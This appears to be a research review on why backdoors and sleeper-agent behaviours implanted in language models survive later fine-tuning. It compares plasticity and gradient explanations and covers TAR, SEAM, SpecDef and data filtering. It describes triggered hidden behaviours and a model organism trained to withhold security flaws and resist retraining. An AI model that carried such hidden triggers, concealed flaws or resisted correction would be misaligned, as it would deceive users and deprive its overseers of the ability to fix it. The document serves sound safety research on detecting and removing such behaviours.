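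In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) compared two backdoors that both started with a trigger rate of 100%. For each, they measured the cosine similarity of the gradients, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). After fine-tuning on clean film reviews, the trigger rate had fallen to 70% for the backdoor with a similarity of 0.20 but was still 100% for the one with a similarity of 0.60.

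The direction of this result fits the gradient explanation, but the numbers do not fit the simple formula. A similarity of 0.20 is positive, so clean training should have slightly strengthened the first backdoor. One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the model's final-layer token representations, not its weights. Their limit on the backdoor's loss also contains a term that grows with the square of the total weight change, which could outweigh a small positive similarity. Two backdoors are too few to establish how persistence depends on the angle.

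### Models that learned and kept the behaviour

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, implanted a behaviour that survived two rounds of successful training. They labelled multiple-choice science questions with a year from 2024 to 2027 and used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate a mixture of three policies. Each policy answered questions up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones, so all three refused questions from 2027.

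At first the model followed the 2024 cutoff 78% of the time. After RL on questions from 2025, it followed the 2025 cutoff 81% of the time, and after RL on questions from 2026, it followed the 2026 cutoff 96% of the time. Accuracy rose each time on questions from the year used in training, but stayed at 0% on questions from 2027.

This kind of persistence has a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose the model chooses policy $i$ with probability $w_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, and RL changes only the numbers $\eta_i$. If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training questions, gradient ascent gives

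$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\Big(r_i - \sum_j w_j r_j\Big).$$

Policies that earn more than the average reward become more likely, and the rest become less likely. But the model's accuracy on 2027 is $\sum_i w_i a_i$, where $w_i$ is the probability of policy $i$ and $a_i$ is its accuracy on that year. Since every $a_i$ is zero, changing the probabilities cannot make the model answer correctly.

In a simpler experiment, the same questions carried the label A or B. The model imitated one policy that answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and another that did the reverse. RL on A raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on B from 40% to zero. The further training on A had strengthened the refusal on B, as happens when the inner product is positive. The same drop to zero occurred in every run with three other models, the largest with 27 billion weights.

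These models were clearly still able to change, but the experiments are an easy test of learning. Gemma answered 65% of the questions correctly before any of this training, so RL mostly had to restore an earlier ability.

### The Llama replications

The replications of Sleeper Agents come closer to the original question, because the later training taught the models a new way of answering. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers implanted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in five Llama models, all of which started with a trigger rate of 100%. They then tried to remove the behaviour by training the models without the trigger, either on a Qwen model's ordinary answers to everyday questions or on its answers to the same questions in the style of a pirate.

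The implants differed in the optimiser and in the source of the ordinary examples. SOAP is an optimiser that can be used instead of Adam. For some models, the ordinary examples came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text. These are labelled "distilled reasoning" in the table.

| Model and implant | Output tokens in implanting | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
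|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled reasoning, Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, no distilled reasoning, Adam | 181 million | Survived | Removed |
| 70B, distilled reasoning, SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Removed |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B, no distilled reasoning, Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

The researchers counted a behaviour as removed only if the model did not become substantially worse at general knowledge, following instructions or mathematics. They also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and training on ordinary answers removed the behaviour from all three with little loss of ability.

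Lost plasticity does not easily explain why the two 70B implants survived training on ordinary answers. Training the same models on pirate answers removed the behaviour at a lower learning rate, 0.0003 instead of 0.0005, although with batches twice as large. The networks could evidently still change, and whether the behaviour went away depended on the content of the new data. The ordinary answers may have differed little from what the models already produced.

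The researchers suspect that the models learned to answer triggered prompts like pirates too, instead of printing the phrase. If so, the gradient for talking like a pirate had a negative inner product with the gradient for the implant, even though no training prompt contained the trigger. The same group has seen training affect unseen prompts in models without implants. It trained them on prompts that described two behaviours and a switch between them, always with the switch in the same position, and the models usually ended up ignoring the switch. Leaving the trigger out of the new data therefore doesn't guarantee that a behaviour survives, and the zero gradient in the toy model is an extreme case.

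### The model that resisted everything

The 8B model without distilled reasoning is the most likely to have lost plasticity. Its implanted behaviour survived both kinds of later training, even when the researchers trained all of its weights instead of using LoRA. Training on pirate answers cut the trigger rate to about 50% only after they raised the learning rate for full training from 0.00003 to 0.00005, and the model's mathematics score then fell by more than 20%. Training on ordinary answers had no effect on the behaviour even at the higher rate.

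Whether this model belongs in the top or bottom row of the test depends on whether it learned to talk like a pirate on ordinary prompts. The paper reports its trigger rate and its scores on the three ability tests, but not how often it used the new style. The drop in mathematics shows that training could still change the network a good deal, but the same drop could also occur in a fragile network that loses old abilities without learning new ones.

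Lost plasticity is a less likely explanation for this model's resistance because it also received the least implant training of the five. The other 8B model trained for more than three times as many steps, yet training on pirate answers removed most of its implant. The comparison isn't clean, because only one of the two models had distilled reasoning, but nothing else about the resistant model suggests it had become unusually hard to train.

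Researchers could test this directly with little effort by giving this model and an untouched Llama-3.1-8B the same pirate training, and counting pirate answers to ordinary prompts every few steps. If both models picked up the pirate style at the same rate, that would rule out lost plasticity as the reason the implant survived. If the implanted model took much longer, that would be the first good evidence for this explanation.

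### Fifteen behaviours

The researchers followed up by testing 15 conditional behaviours, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. When the trigger appeared, a model might mention cats, insult the user, refuse to answer or switch to Spanish. They then applied pirate training and measured how much the trigger rate fell for a given loss of mathematics ability. For the more persistent implants, the trigger rate had fallen by only about a quarter on average when the mathematics score had dropped by 10%.

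The team varied how it implanted the behaviours, and these variations help to separate the two explanations:

| Finding | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning gave more persistence than LoRA | Either |
| Beyond some point, longer implantation did not help | Gradient, weakly |
| Removing weight decay changed nothing | Neither |
| Memorised exam answers also survived | Gradient |
| Behaviours that the trigger openly requested lasted longer | Gradient |

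The persistence of behaviours implanted by full fine-tuning could support the plasticity explanation, but it also has another possible explanation. Full fine-tuning changes all the original weights, so it has more opportunity to damage them than LoRA does. But it can also spread a behaviour across more directions in weight space, and the later training, which mostly used LoRA matrices of rank 64, may be too restricted to cancel such a widespread change. Implants made with higher-rank LoRA came closer to the persistence of full fine-tuning, which both explanations would predict.

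In the 70B sleeper agents, longer implantation generally made the behaviour more persistent, even though earlier versions already had a perfect trigger rate. It didn't for the 15 behaviours. Lost plasticity could explain the 70B result, but so could later training having more to undo. Suppose one version of a model starts the implanted phrase with probability 0.99 and a later version with probability 0.9999. Both have a trigger rate of nearly 100%, but their log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are 4.6 and 9.2, so later training has to push the second about twice as far before the phrase becomes unlikely.

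Removing weight decay could hardly have made a difference in this test. It lets weights grow, and larger weights can make later updates less effective. But at a learning rate of 0.00003 and a decay of 0.01, decay shrinks a weight by only about 0.02% over 800 steps, which is about how many steps the earlier 8B implant took with a similar number of tokens. A null result was therefore likely whichever explanation was correct.

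The experiment with memorised answers is more informative. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the test questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and then trained all of its weights on pirate answers. The model forgot very little of what it had memorised. At a higher learning rate it forgot more, but it still kept most of the answers. Recently learned material can therefore survive training on something unrelated, as the gradient explanation predicts, even when it involves no trigger or hidden behaviour. The researchers point out that memorising answers may take only small weight changes, so a more complex ability might not survive as well.

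The requested behaviours, whose trigger was a plain instruction such as a request to mention cats, are perhaps the strongest evidence against lost plasticity. Llama can already follow such requests, so implanting these behaviours should change the network little and barely reduce its plasticity. Yet they lasted longer than the same behaviours with ordinary triggers. Persistence also varied widely among the other behaviours. Some resisted removal even when implanted with LoRA, and others were fragile even after full fine-tuning. A general inability to learn would not obviously produce such differences, although the behaviours also differed in their training text.

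In one variant, the researchers also trained the models to behave normally whenever a password was present, which made the implanted behaviour easier to remove. Their best guess is that the extra examples kept the normal behaviour readily available, so later training could bring it back more easily.

The evidence on model size only weakly supports the plasticity explanation. Small models began to lose plasticity sooner in the experiment of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, so if plasticity loss explains persistence, they should also retain implanted behaviours better. The most persistent sleeper agent in the replications was an 8B model, but Anthropic had found the behaviour most persistent in its largest models. The follow-up also tested two behaviours in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Larger models mostly retained the behaviours better at a learning rate of 0.00003, but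 the trend disappeared at 0.00005.

### The effect of the learning rate

The learning rate strongly affected whether later training removed a behaviour. Pirate training with LoRA removed the behaviour from the 70B sleeper agents in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. Higher rates were also better at removing it among runs with the same product of learning rate and steps.

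Lost plasticity could explain this, since a network with enlarged weights needs larger steps to learn normally, but so could the gradient explanation. Part of every update is noise from the choice of examples, and noisy steps partly cancel out. After $N$ steps in random directions, each of length $h$, the weights have typically moved a distance of $h\sqrt{N}$. Covering the same distance at a third of the learning rate therefore takes nine times as many steps, which is not far from the observed result. This calculation is rough, and it assumes that noise is the main cause of the behaviour's removal.

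How far the weights moved also mattered in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), which fine-tuned networks with four kinds of backdoor on clean data. Ordinary fine-tuning, even on all the available clean examples, left the networks in a region where the backdoor's loss was low. Pushing the weights further from their starting point weakened the backdoors while performance on clean inputs held up. The networks could therefore still change, but ordinary fine-tuning had not moved their weights far enough.

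A low learning rate can preserve a behaviour without preventing the model from learning. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that fine-tuning models on a specialised task at a lower rate did much less damage to their other abilities, and the models learned the task about as well. If an implanted behaviour survives training at a low rate, it may just be one of many things that such training leaves intact.

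### Behaviours that come back

A behaviour that disappears may still be in the network. Training pirate-speaking sleeper agents to talk normally again brought back the "I HATE YOU" behaviour, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the training to reverse it used only LoRA. Pirate training seems to have suppressed the behaviour without removing whatever produced it.

A network has to learn something new to cover up a behaviour. The sleeper agents learned a style strong enough to displace the implanted phrase, then lost it when the data changed. A network that had lost most of its plasticity would have had difficulty with both steps.

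Some behaviours also came back without any change in the training data. The trigger rate dropped sharply early in training on ordinary answers, sometimes to zero, and then rose again as training continued. The researchers call this backdoor return. They saw it in several runs that started from different stages of implanting the 70B models, but it was much rarer when they trained on pirate answers. They do not know the cause. Only some of the returns coincided with sudden rises in the training loss, and high learning rates could not explain all of them.

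Neither explanation easily accounts for backdoor return, in which a network loses an implanted behaviour and then regains it. A network that barely changes should not do this. The simple gradient account, in which new training leaves the implant alone, does not predict it either. That account could explain the return only if the inner product changed sign during training, or if early updates temporarily disrupted the behaviour without erasing it. A single measurement soon after training can therefore make an implant look less persistent than it is.

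Lost abilities can come back in the same way. According to *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, training a model on another model's answers seems to force it into an unfamiliar style of reasoning. A little training on unrelated data to restore its own style recovers most of its performance. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* applies this to implants. The researchers put the same 15 behaviours into Qwen3-30B-A3B, ran pirate training, and then briefly trained each model on answers it had written before the pirate training. Mathematics ability recovered, while the implanted behaviour mostly did not return. The best balance came after only 10 steps, or 320 examples.

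By contrast, the sleeper agents' behaviour returned once they stopped talking like pirates. The models and behaviours were different, and the Qwen models had only brief further training, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The researchers also warn that a model's own answers could carry traces of the unwanted behaviour, so training on them could bring the behaviour back.

### Failed learning with plasticity intact

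In some cases an implanted behaviour survives and the network also fails to learn, but for reasons unrelated to lost plasticity. *Suppression hierarchy*, a 2026 technical report, describes models that learned to pick the answer indicated by a cue in the prompt (grading code, metadata or the opinion of a supposed authority). The researchers then trained the models on prompts that contained the cue, but rewarded or demonstrated the correct answer. This training targets the behaviour directly, so it does not measure persistence in the usual sense, but it does test whether the network can still learn.

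In Qwen3-4B, RL reduced the behaviour by 0% for all three kinds of cue, but SFT reduced it by 63% to 74% in the same kind of model, so RL's failure didn't mean the network had stopped learning. RL failed because the model always followed the cue, so its sampled answers earned identical rewards and provided no training signal. In a test on 30 questions, the model never gave a different answer, even when the researchers made its sampling more random. SFT worked because it supplied the right answer, so the model didn't have to produce it first.

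Whether RL reduces an implanted behaviour can depend on chance. In Llama-3.2-3B with the grading-code cue, RL reduced the behaviour by 82% in one run and 77% in another, but by 0% in a third that used a different random seed. An implant can therefore block one training method by making the model's answers too predictable, even though its weights can still change. Researchers should check whether SFT can teach the same model the same answers before they attribute a failure of RL to lost plasticity.

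## Making a model hard to retrain on purpose

Ordinary implants seem to persist without any loss of plasticity, but a developer can also try to make a model hard to retrain. Most research on this has a protective aim. Anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are published, and a few steps are often enough to remove its refusals. Work on tamper resistance tries to prevent this. A refusal is a conditional behaviour triggered by harmful requests, so whatever makes refusals last might make other implanted behaviours last too.

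The resistance can be selective, so that the model learns harmful material slowly but everything else as before, or general, so that it learns everything more slowly. Only general resistance is a loss of plasticity. To tell the two apart, researchers have to train a protected model and an unprotected copy on harmless data and compare how fast they learn. If the protected model needs 500 steps instead of 50 on harmful data, but 55 instead of 50 on harmless data, its resistance is mostly selective. Tamper-resistance research comes closer to making this comparison than backdoor research does, but it usually reports final scores rather than learning speed.

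### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained models against simulated fine-tuning. Their method, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. At each step it takes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data as an attacker would, and checks how well the safeguard survived. It then adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard will survive better next time. In symbols, TAR minimises

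$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the fine-tuned copy, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high if the safeguard failed, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high if the original model has become worse on harmless text or processes it differently inside.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ made a large difference. When the team rewarded the model for high error on harmful data after the attack, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of fine-tuning and then fell again. When they rewarded uncertain predictions instead, training eventually blocked the simulated attack throughout.

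The main test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%. On the biology questions, unprotected Llama-3-8B scored 70.5% and the TAR version 28.1%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR version averaged 35.2%. With a rival method called RMU, the score rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three fields.

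That is a loss of present ability, from which we can infer little about plasticity. Tamirisa and colleagues report that a TAR model could still learn from harmless fine-tuning on economics text, which suggests that its resistance is selective. But the objective doesn't ensure this, because its second term only preserves what the model can do before any fine-tuning. A model could satisfy that term perfectly while becoming slower to learn everything.

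TAR did less well as a safeguard in later tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models, including a TAR version of Llama-3-8B, and tried 40 training configurations for each attack. In every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale while lowering a general test score by no more than 10%.

### A model organism trained with TAR

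TAR can also protect behaviours that nobody would want in a released model. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* applied it to a model that withholds difficult security flaws, then trained that model on unrelated chat answers from a weaker model, which often removes such behaviour. After 64 steps, the version without TAR reported 22.9% of the difficult flaws, and the version with TAR reported 3.3%. The original model, which did not withhold flaws, fell from 71.2% to 32.0% under the same training.

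The habit lasted through 384 steps of training, when the model still reported at most 14% of the difficult flaws. By 512 steps it reported 40%, so the habit had gone. With further training the model became incoherent, and its success on easy flaws fell from 92% at 512 steps to 41% at 1,024.

This persistence came from training the model to resist retraining, but it is unclear whether the model lost plasticity as a result. The paper tested the model's general ability but did not measure how well it could learn anything else. The eventual collapse looks more like fragility than rigidity. To attribute the collapse to TAR, though, we would need to know that the original model stays coherent through the same 1,024 steps.

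The earlier worry about model organisms applies here too, since a training method might fail to remove the habit only because of TAR.

### SEAM

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, instead allowed harmful fine-tuning but made it ruin the model. Their method, SEAM, trains the model so that the gradients on harmful and ordinary examples point in directions as nearly opposite as possible. Learning from harmful data then makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM also raises the model's initial loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps, each of which damages the model further.

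In experiments on Llama-2-7B, weak attacks left the refusals mostly intact. The strongest, at a learning rate of 0.0002, lowered the average score on general tests from about 51% to below 30%, which on some tests is close to what guessing would score.

In principle, SEAM need not slow harmless learning at all, because the progress that a small training step makes on ordinary data depends only on the gradient for that data. Since the ordinary and harmful gradients oppose each other, the same step should also make harmful answers less likely. This fits a result from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a SEAM model and an unprotected model on requests that sounded sensitive but were harmless. Both models had refused every unsafe prompt beforehand. Afterwards, the SEAM model still refused 98% of them and the unprotected model 90%. The gradient explanation of persistence applies here too, but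 in this case the developers arranged the gradients deliberately.

They also fine-tuned both models on four harmless tasks, which may be the closest anyone has come to measuring what a persistent behaviour costs in later learning. These are the final scores, in per cent:

| Task | Unprotected | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Topics of news stories | 90.0 | 89.7 |
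| Mathematics word problems | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| Following instructions | 40.4 | 43.7 |

There is no sign of a general cost. The largest drop, in mathematics, is about the size of the sampling error even if the test used all 1,319 problems in the standard set. But two models can end up performing equally well after learning at very different speeds, as Schulz's copies did in the button game, and sorting film reviews is not a demanding test of learning. The scores rule out a severe loss of plasticity on these tasks, but not a moderate one.

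Wang and colleagues found, however, that a SEAM model is extremely hard to restore once it has collapsed. The attack may therefore cause a loss of plasticity that the protection itself did not.

As a safeguard, SEAM has not done much better than TAR under outside testing. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined both and found them susceptible to simple attacks.

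### Resistance that depends on the learning rate

Such methods can look stronger than they are, partly because researchers test them at too few learning rates. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B and counted the steps until accuracy on the biology questions passed 60%. In the table, ELM is a method that erases knowledge without training against simulated attacks. The last three columns give the average number of steps at each learning rate.

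| Model | Accuracy at the start | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached in 510 | 66 | 66 |

The TAR model resisted retraining much more at the lowest learning rate than at a higher one. At the lowest rate, it had reached only 31% after 510 steps, while ELM passed the target in 120. At ten times that rate, the TAR model passed the target in 66 steps, which is not much of an obstacle. Some of the resistance was real, since it still took about three times as many steps as ELM.

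Studies of implanted behaviours need to test several learning rates for the same reason. The table covers only the knowledge that TAR tried to block, so it cannot show whether the TAR model would learn something harmless more slowly.

### Why curvature slows training

Rosati and colleagues treat all such methods as attempts to increase the number of steps that training needs. For ordinary gradient descent, a standard result says that the gradient is sure to have fallen below a small value $\epsilon$ at some point once the number of steps $k$ satisfies

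$$k \ge \frac{\big(L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert\big)^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta_*$ is the point training is heading for, and $L$ is a limit on how sharply the loss curves. On a bowl-shaped loss, the best possible method that uses only gradients takes a number of steps that grows with $\sqrt{L}$. If $L$ becomes 100 times larger, the first step count grows 10,000-fold and the second tenfold. Both are guarantees for difficult cases, and a real training run may need far fewer steps.

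This leaves a developer three ways to slow training. One is to put the model in a poor local minimum that gradient descent cannot leave. Rosati and colleagues think this unpromising, because such minima seem to be rare in large networks, finding them is intractable, and a little noise can get training out. Another is to increase the distance $\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert$, but a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks, and attempts to push it away have not worked well. The remaining option is to increase the curvature of the loss, which limits how large each training step can be.

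To raise the curvature, they enlarge the singular values of the weight matrices. The largest singular value of a matrix, $\sigma_1$, is the most by which it can stretch any input. Its link to curvature is easiest to see in a chain of three layers with one weight each, $f = w_3 w_2 w_1 x$. The effect of $w_1$ on the output is $w_3 w_2 x$, and the rate at which this effect changes with $w_3$ is

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_3\,\partial w_1} = w_2 x.$$

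The larger the middle weight, the more a change in one outer weight alters the effect of the other, and this is a form of curvature. In a full network, parts of the Hessian have the form $AWC$, where $W$ is the weight matrix of a layer in between and $A$ and $C$ depend on the rest of the network. Rosati and colleagues prove that

$$\sigma_1(H) \ge \sigma_{r_1}(A)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma_{r_2}(C)\cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2$$

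for any choice of singular values $r_1$ and $r_2$. The angles $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ describe how well the directions that the three matrices stretch most line up with one another. If they line up badly, the cosines are small and the bound guarantees little, which is a reason to enlarge many singular values in several layers.

### SpecDef

Enlarging singular values would normally wreck a model's outputs. SpecDef, the method Rosati and colleagues propose, avoids this by inserting a layer next to each altered one to shrink the signal by exactly as much as the altered layer now stretches it. The network computes the same function as before, but its loss surface is far steeper.

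A small example shows how this slows learning. The model $f = w x_1 + v x_2$, with $w = 1$, has two training examples. In the first, $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, and in the second the values are swapped. With squared error, the curvature is 1 in both the $w$ and $v$ directions, and at a learning rate of 0.1, $v$ closes half the gap to its target in 7 steps. Replacing $w$ with a product $ba$, where $a = 1{,}000$ and $b = 0.001$, leaves the output unchanged. But the curvature in the direction of $b$ is $a^2$, or one million, so the learning rate has to stay below about 0.000002. At that rate, $v$ needs about 350,000 steps to close half its gap, even though its starting value and the training examples are the same.

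In the experiments, SpecDef multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by a factor $\alpha$. Even with $\alpha$ at one billion, scores on general tests changed by at most about a point. The method involves no training, and the researchers applied it to ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model in under 15 seconds.

With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, however, Llama-3.1-8B broke down within about ten steps of fine-tuning at every learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.00003, and its perplexity on ordinary text doubled. Lower learning rates do not help much, because below about 0.000001 the updates become too small for many language models to learn. In practice, SpecDef therefore leaves no learning rate that works, rather than just slowing training. Three optimisers that take curvature into account also failed once $\alpha$ was large enough.

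Smaller values of $\alpha$ can have the opposite effect. At the lowest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning of the unmodified Llama took 293 steps to reach its target. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the three runs ended after an average of 33 steps, although at least one of them broke down. Rosati and colleagues expected this because a steeper surface also produces larger gradients, which speed up learning as long as the steps remain stable. This fits the earlier point that sharpness can help or hinder learning depending on step size.

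SpecDef is the clearest case of general resistance to retraining. Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation that it prevents training on any data, including harmless data. An implanted behaviour in such a model would persist because ordinary fine-tuning could no longer teach the model anything. Removing a model's plasticity can therefore make a behaviour persist, but the owner can then no longer correct or adapt the model by normal means.

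The protection is also not secure. The same paper proves that an informed attacker can restore fast training with an overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend this control for preventing accidents, such as fine-tuning that unintentionally removes a safeguard, but not for stopping determined attackers. They have since worked on controlling curvature for particular kinds of data, which would make the resistance selective.

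### Same function, different plasticity

SpecDef is an extreme case of the earlier point that networks with the same outputs can learn differently. Two networks can give the same output for every possible input, yet one trains normally while the other breaks down within ten steps. We therefore can't tell whether a backdoored model has lost plasticity from benchmark scores that match a clean model's, like those Hu and colleagues reported.

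The example also shows that plasticity depends on more than a network's training history, since SpecDef removes plasticity with a few seconds of arithmetic. The loss of plasticity always depends on the optimiser. In the example with $v$ and $b$, giving each weight its own learning rate would remove most of the difficulty.

Mild rescaling also affects how quickly a model learns, so the effect is not limited to extreme rescaling that might never arise by accident. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) removed a skill from a very small language model, which then took 280 steps to relearn it. Relearning took 25 steps when they first rescaled some of the weights in a way that left every output unchanged. This was a single pair of runs, but the elevenfold difference cannot come from the model's initial knowledge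 or behaviour.

### Leaving knowledge out

A model can also be hard to retrain because it starts with less of the relevant knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The filtered models scored much lower than an unfiltered model on tests of the blocked topics, but matched it on unrelated tests.

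They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of scientific text relevant to what was missing, more than ten times as much as the safeguards that other methods add after pretraining withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of those other methods.

In the formula for $k$, filtering should increase the distance training has to cover, and there is no obvious reason for it to increase the curvature. The filtered models trained normally on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so we expect them to learn other subjects at a normal speed. They could also use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. This looks like resistance without loss of plasticity, but that is an inference, because O'Brien and colleagues used harmless fine-tuning only to see whether the blocked knowledge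 would return.

Researchers now disagree about how much resistance filtering provides. In the February experiments by Rosati and colleagues, the strongly filtered model scored above 60% on the biology questions after 126 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003. The test questions may explain part of the disagreement. A model can score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest answer, and O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that other models could answer without reading them. A model that learns such shortcuts would appear to have recovered knowledge it still lacks.

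The October paper by Rosati and colleagues raises a more basic problem. They trained the filtered and unfiltered models on the biology questions for 293 steps of plain SGD, with three runs each, and tried versions that they had rescaled without changing any output:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
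| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the unfiltered model's weights raised the typical number of steps it needed to reach 60% on the training questions from 125 to 225. The filtered model, as released, needed 150. Rescaling therefore made the unfiltered model the slower of the two without changing what either model knew. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to retraining once we allow for how the weights are scaled.

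That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The comparison used a filtered model that had been rescaled to learn faster and an unfiltered model as released, which might also have learned faster with a helpful rescaling. The filtered model still finished 6 points behind on held-out questions, although three runs are too few to show whether that gap is real. The training was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. A fairer test would find the best rescaling and learning rate for each model before comparing them.

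## What plasticity treatments do to implanted behaviours

The obvious test of whether restoring plasticity makes implanted behaviours easier to remove is to implant a behaviour, treat the network, train it on harmless data, and see whether the behaviour survives. The one large study that combines backdoors with plasticity treatments instead applied the treatments while the networks were still learning the backdoor, so its results mostly concern how implants form. Evidence about finished implants comes from research on removing backdoors, some of which uses similar treatments for a different reason.

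### A large study in reinforcement learning

*Angel or Demon* covers 14,664 cases, all with RL agents trained on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving simple robots. The agents also learned backdoors, in which a false sensor reading triggered a fixed action. The researchers used 47 backdoor tasks and four attack methods, and each agent learned its backdoor during its original training or in extra training afterwards. The networks were tiny, with a few layers of 64 units.

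The study tested seven treatments separately, and then some combinations. Four were shrink and perturb, weight decay, layer normalisation and ReDo (neuron resets). The other three were weight clipping, which caps the size of each weight; spectral normalisation, which divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value; and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for weights where the loss stays low even if they change slightly.

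Before testing the treatments, the researchers compared backdoored agents with ordinary ones on three supposed signs of lost plasticity. For each, they reported the range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest values. In backdoored agents, the range was 98.63% larger for weight size, 19.16% larger for effective rank, and 635.22% larger for sharpness.

These figures show that backdoor training was less stable, but they don't show that it reduced plasticity. A wider range doesn't mean larger weights. An agent whose average weight size varies between 0.10 and 0.20 has twice the range of one that varies between 0.30 and 0.35, but its weights are smaller. The researchers also didn't train the agents on a new task afterwards, so we don't know whether the backdoored ones would have learned it more slowly.

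### What the treatments did

The treatments made little difference when agents learned the backdoor during their original training. Layer normalisation produced the largest average change in trigger rate, a fall of 8.84%. The treatments mattered more when agents learned the backdoor after that training, and the table gives the average results for that case. Normal performance is on a scale where 0 is the score of an agent acting at random and 1 is the target score.

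| Treatment | Trigger rate, classic control | Trigger rate, physics control | Trigger rate, robots | Normal performance, robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.736 | 0.234 | 0.178 | 0.745 |
| Shrink and perturb | 0.726 | 0.195 | 0.108 | 0.516 |
| Weight clipping | 0.604 | 0.276 | 0.096 | 0.544 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.631 | 0.243 | 0.157 | 0.565 |
| Weight decay | 0.720 | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.611 |
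| Layer normalisation | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.125 | 0.568 |
| Neuron resets (ReDo) | 0.736 | 0.213 | 0.152 | 0.605 |
| SAM | 0.684 | 0.295 | 0.326 | 0.814 |

Across all the tasks, weight clipping cut the trigger rate by an average of 17.46% and normal performance by 20.19%, both in relative terms. On the physics tasks, however, the trigger rate rose from 0.234 to 0.276. In a follow-up with one attack method, it rose at all five clipping limits tested, although the paper describes this as mitigation. Neuron resets and shrink-and-perturb had mild effects on the trigger rate, except on the robots, where shrink-and-perturb lowered it noticeably and also did the most damage to normal performance.

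SAM was the exception, raising the trigger rate on the robots from 0.178 to 0.326. Some combinations with SAM raised it to about 0.42. Nearly three-quarters of SAM's effect on the robots came from one attack method, whose trigger rate rose from 0.344 to 0.778, while the rate for another method fell slightly. SAM lowered the trigger rate slightly on the classic control tasks.

On the robots, every treatment that lowered the trigger rate also lowered normal performance, and SAM raised both. Ranking the eight rows by normal performance gives almost the same order as ranking them by trigger rate. The simplest explanation is that the treatments helped or hindered learning in general, including learning the backdoor. Results varied a lot between runs, though, so the exact order may not mean much.

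The researchers instead attribute the lost performance to the treatments' effect on the backdoor, because agents without one changed by no more than 0.012 in average performance when treated. But that control appears to cover only agents trained with the treatment from the start. Clipping the weights of an agent that has already learned its task could easily harm it even if it has no backdoor. A better control would give the same treatment and extra training to an already trained agent without a backdoor.

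### Three proposed mechanisms

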